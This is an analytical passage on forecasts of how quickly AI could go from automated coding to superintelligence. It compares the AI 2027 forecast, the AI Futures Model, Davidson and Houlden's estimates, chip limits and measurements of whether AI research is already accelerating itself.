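The multiplier for a superhuman coder is only 5, although such a system is expected to speed up coding about a hundredfold. This is because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

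A short calculation reproduces most of the forecast. Let H be the months that people would need for a step, p the multiplier at the start and q the multiplier at the end. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage for each equal share of the work, the step takes

(H / p) × (1 − p/q) / ln(q/p)

With the median estimates, this gives:

| Step | People alone | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
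| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
| Total | 118 years | | 10.3 months |

The full simulation, which allows some steps to take far longer than expected, gave 13 months. If the multiplier had stayed at 5, the same work would have taken almost 24 years. So the result depends mostly on how fast the multiplier grows.

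The human-only estimates are very uncertain. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the whole window from superhuman coder to superintelligence is correspondingly wide, from 3 months to more than 870 months. Forecasters disagreed even about the shortest step, from coder to researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was 0.3 years (about four months), while four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had a combined median of 0.55 years (about seven months).

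### The feedback equation

The multiplier grows because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Most takeoff models describe this with some version of one equation. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R / A^β

Here k is a constant, and β is how much harder new improvements become as developers use up the easy ones. Once AI does the research, R depends on A. If R grows in proportion to A^m, then

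growth rate of A = k × A^(m − β)

If the company adds no people or chips, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when m is larger than β and slows when m is smaller. The company can offset that slowdown only by continuing to add people or chips.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, research effort doubles whenever efficiency does (m = 1), and a dangerously capable model is ten doublings away, which is about a thousandfold gain in efficiency:

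| β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 60 months |
| 1.25 | 19% longer | 148 months |

The first doubling takes six months in all three cases, so someone watching it could not tell whether the window would last less than two years or more than twelve. By the fourth doubling the difference would be obvious, since that doubling would take about two months in the top row and ten in the bottom row. But by then, more than three-quarters of the window in the top row would be over.

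### The AI Futures Model

The AI 2027 forecast roughly matches the top row, because in it each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced it with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose median case is close to the bottom row.

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. In the second, AI develops research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researchers. In the third, AI does all the research, and its taste may or may not improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

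With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. This is slower than the AI 2027 forecast mainly because the team looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures, and concluded that taste would improve more gradually than they had assumed. The estimate is uncertain, so doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast.

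Slower doublings don't necessarily mean a very long takeoff, because this model also includes growth in computing power. With Lifland's parameters, the median time to superintelligence is about five years from an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. There is a 26% chance that this takes less than one year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three.

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than his model predicts. He raises the two chances to 30% and 60%, and his median is about two years. The model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips, and it assumes that researchers can't switch to questions that need fewer experiments. Kokotajlo's median is about a year and a half. Both men used their judgment to shorten the model's window by three years or more, which is longer than most of the windows in this debate.

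During 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward the date at which it expects the window to open. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. A November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

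In the model, windows that open earlier also tend to be shorter. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the AI 2027 forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure that this link is real, because if AI takes longer to automate coding, companies will have far more chips by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

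### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress would follow from better software alone once AI has fully automated AI research. Their answer depends on how much faster research goes at first, how quickly the returns to research diminish, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

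Turning this into a window requires an assumption about how far away the dangerous model is. The window has about a 60% chance of lasting less than 12 months if that model is three years away at the recent pace of progress, and a 20% chance if it is ten years away.

In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. Using this result requires the same kind of decision. If the pace rose smoothly to ten times today's, those 18 months would contain almost six years of progress at the current rate. A model that would otherwise be three years away would arrive after about 13 months, and one six months away after about four and a half. Davidson co-wrote the paper with 21 others, so it is not an independent check on his own work.

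### When chips set the pace

AI software may not improve far without more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider evidence that past improvements in AI software have mostly helped large training runs. If new algorithms work only at large scale, a company that automates its research but stops adding chips will soon develop algorithms that it doesn't have enough chips to use.

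They illustrate an extreme case in which capability C depends on software efficiency A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better software raises capability as usual until A overtakes T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more compute, even if the software keeps improving.

Cunningham and colleagues do not convert this into months, but the earlier example can be converted. Ten doublings of capability would need five doublings of training compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that rate five doublings take 26 to 30 months. If compute only doubled each year, they would take 60 months, and if it stopped growing, the dangerous model would never be built.

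If companies keep buying chips at the usual rate, a limit on chips lengthens the window by only a few months. The thousandfold gain takes little more than two years, compared with 20 months in the fastest software case. The limit has a much larger effect if money, electricity or local opposition slows the supply of chips. In the United States, at least 20 data-centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

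The extreme case may also rest on a misreading of the past. Developers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were building larger models and had no reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

### The windows in months

The figures below differ in what they measure, so a larger number does not always mean a slower forecast.

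| Source | Opens with | Closes with | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superhuman researcher | 4 (80% range 0 to 12) |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 13 (80% range 3 to more than 870) |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's parameters | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 60; 26% chance of under 12 |
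| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 24; 30% chance of under 12 |
| Kokotajlo's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 18 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research | Three years of progress at the recent pace | 60% chance of under 12 |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Research ten times as fast | About 18, if returns stay high and nothing else limits progress |
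| Chip-limited example | Any chosen starting model | A thousandfold gain in capability | 26 to 30; 60 if compute doubles yearly |

Most of the central figures fall between 1 and 2.5 years. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson contributed to most of the rows and all the models share the same basic equation. The windows that end with superintelligence also overstate the time available if serious danger arrives before then.

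### Whether AI research is already accelerating itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback is yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. Both software efficiency and research inputs seem to have roughly tripled each year, which makes β about 1. The remaining unknown is m, which they split into two parts:

m = 6.5 × x

The 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing power and Epoch AI's capabilities index, and x is the proportional increase in research effort for each point on that index. For m to reach β, each point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

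Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. That puts m slightly below 0.6. With people and chips held fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

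Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

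The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth that counts improvements at every stage of training. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, β falls to about 0.48 and the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also have grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding. Nobody outside the companies has the spending data to settle this.

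The fourfold gain is also self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4% per point. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster.

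Developers have published other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic also compared its own models' research decisions with those of human researchers, which is closer to measuring what the AI Futures Model calls taste. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If the result holds up, it is the most worrying of the developers' figures, because taste is the part of research that agents have so far done worst.

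The window could still be short. The condition describes what would happen if companies stopped adding researchers and chips, but they are adding both quickly. In the chip-limited example, a thousandfold gain took little more than two years even without the feedback.

### Objections to the models

The most common objection to takeoff models is that their important parameters are guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this, and say in a disclaimer added to their forecast in December 2025 that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. They argue that modelling is still useful because it exposes assumptions that would otherwise go unstated, and their website lets readers substitute their own. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when coding will be automated. He does not expect much evidence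 on takeoff within a year, and thinks disagreements about how to build the model matter more than disagreements about which values to put into it.

Errors in the models can be larger than the windows they produce. The team's earlier model of when AI would automate coding did not properly account for diminishing returns, left out the computing power needed for experiments and contained a bug. Corrections and new parameter estimates moved the central date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Updates in 2026 then moved it part of the way back, so a safety plan that needed the window to open in a particular year would have changed twice in twelve months.

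In *When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts objects to the size of the speed-up in AI 2027, where research eventually runs about 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, or almost seven years of progress a day. Second Thoughts wants a fuller account of the activities that make up AI research, since one slow activity could hold back all the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland do separate running experiments from choosing them, and their low multiplier for a superhuman coder reflects the time still spent waiting for experiments to run. They have much less evidence for the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, because no research team has worked at anything like those speeds.

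Two often-cited delays are that training a new model takes months and that testing an algorithm can take a great deal of computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025) examine both in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and find possible workarounds that could still allow runaway progress. Researchers have barely begun to test whether these workarounds are good enough. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but got inconclusive results. A company could find out more by giving some teams extra AI labour and others extra chips, and comparing their progress.

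None of these models includes Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. That limit matters less in the AI Futures Model, where the fastest takeoffs come from better judgment rather than more copies of the AI.

Some corrections to the models would make the predicted takeoff faster. In a discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, someone replying on its behalf conceded that the simulation used too narrow a range for how far software can improve. The estimates came from asking various people how much more efficient than the brain AI might become. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic intelligence explosions.

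The most important simplification for interpretability may be that most of these models treat ability as a single quantity. The AI Futures Project says that its translation from research skill to general ability is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from broad ones, and think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate first because a program can check the results. Hacking is also fairly easy to check, since an attack either gets in or does not, but it is harder to check a judgment about whether a model has a hidden goal. If narrow abilities accelerate first, dangerous hacking ability could therefore arrive well before agents that can do the harder part of an audit, even if both would appear at the same point on a single scale.
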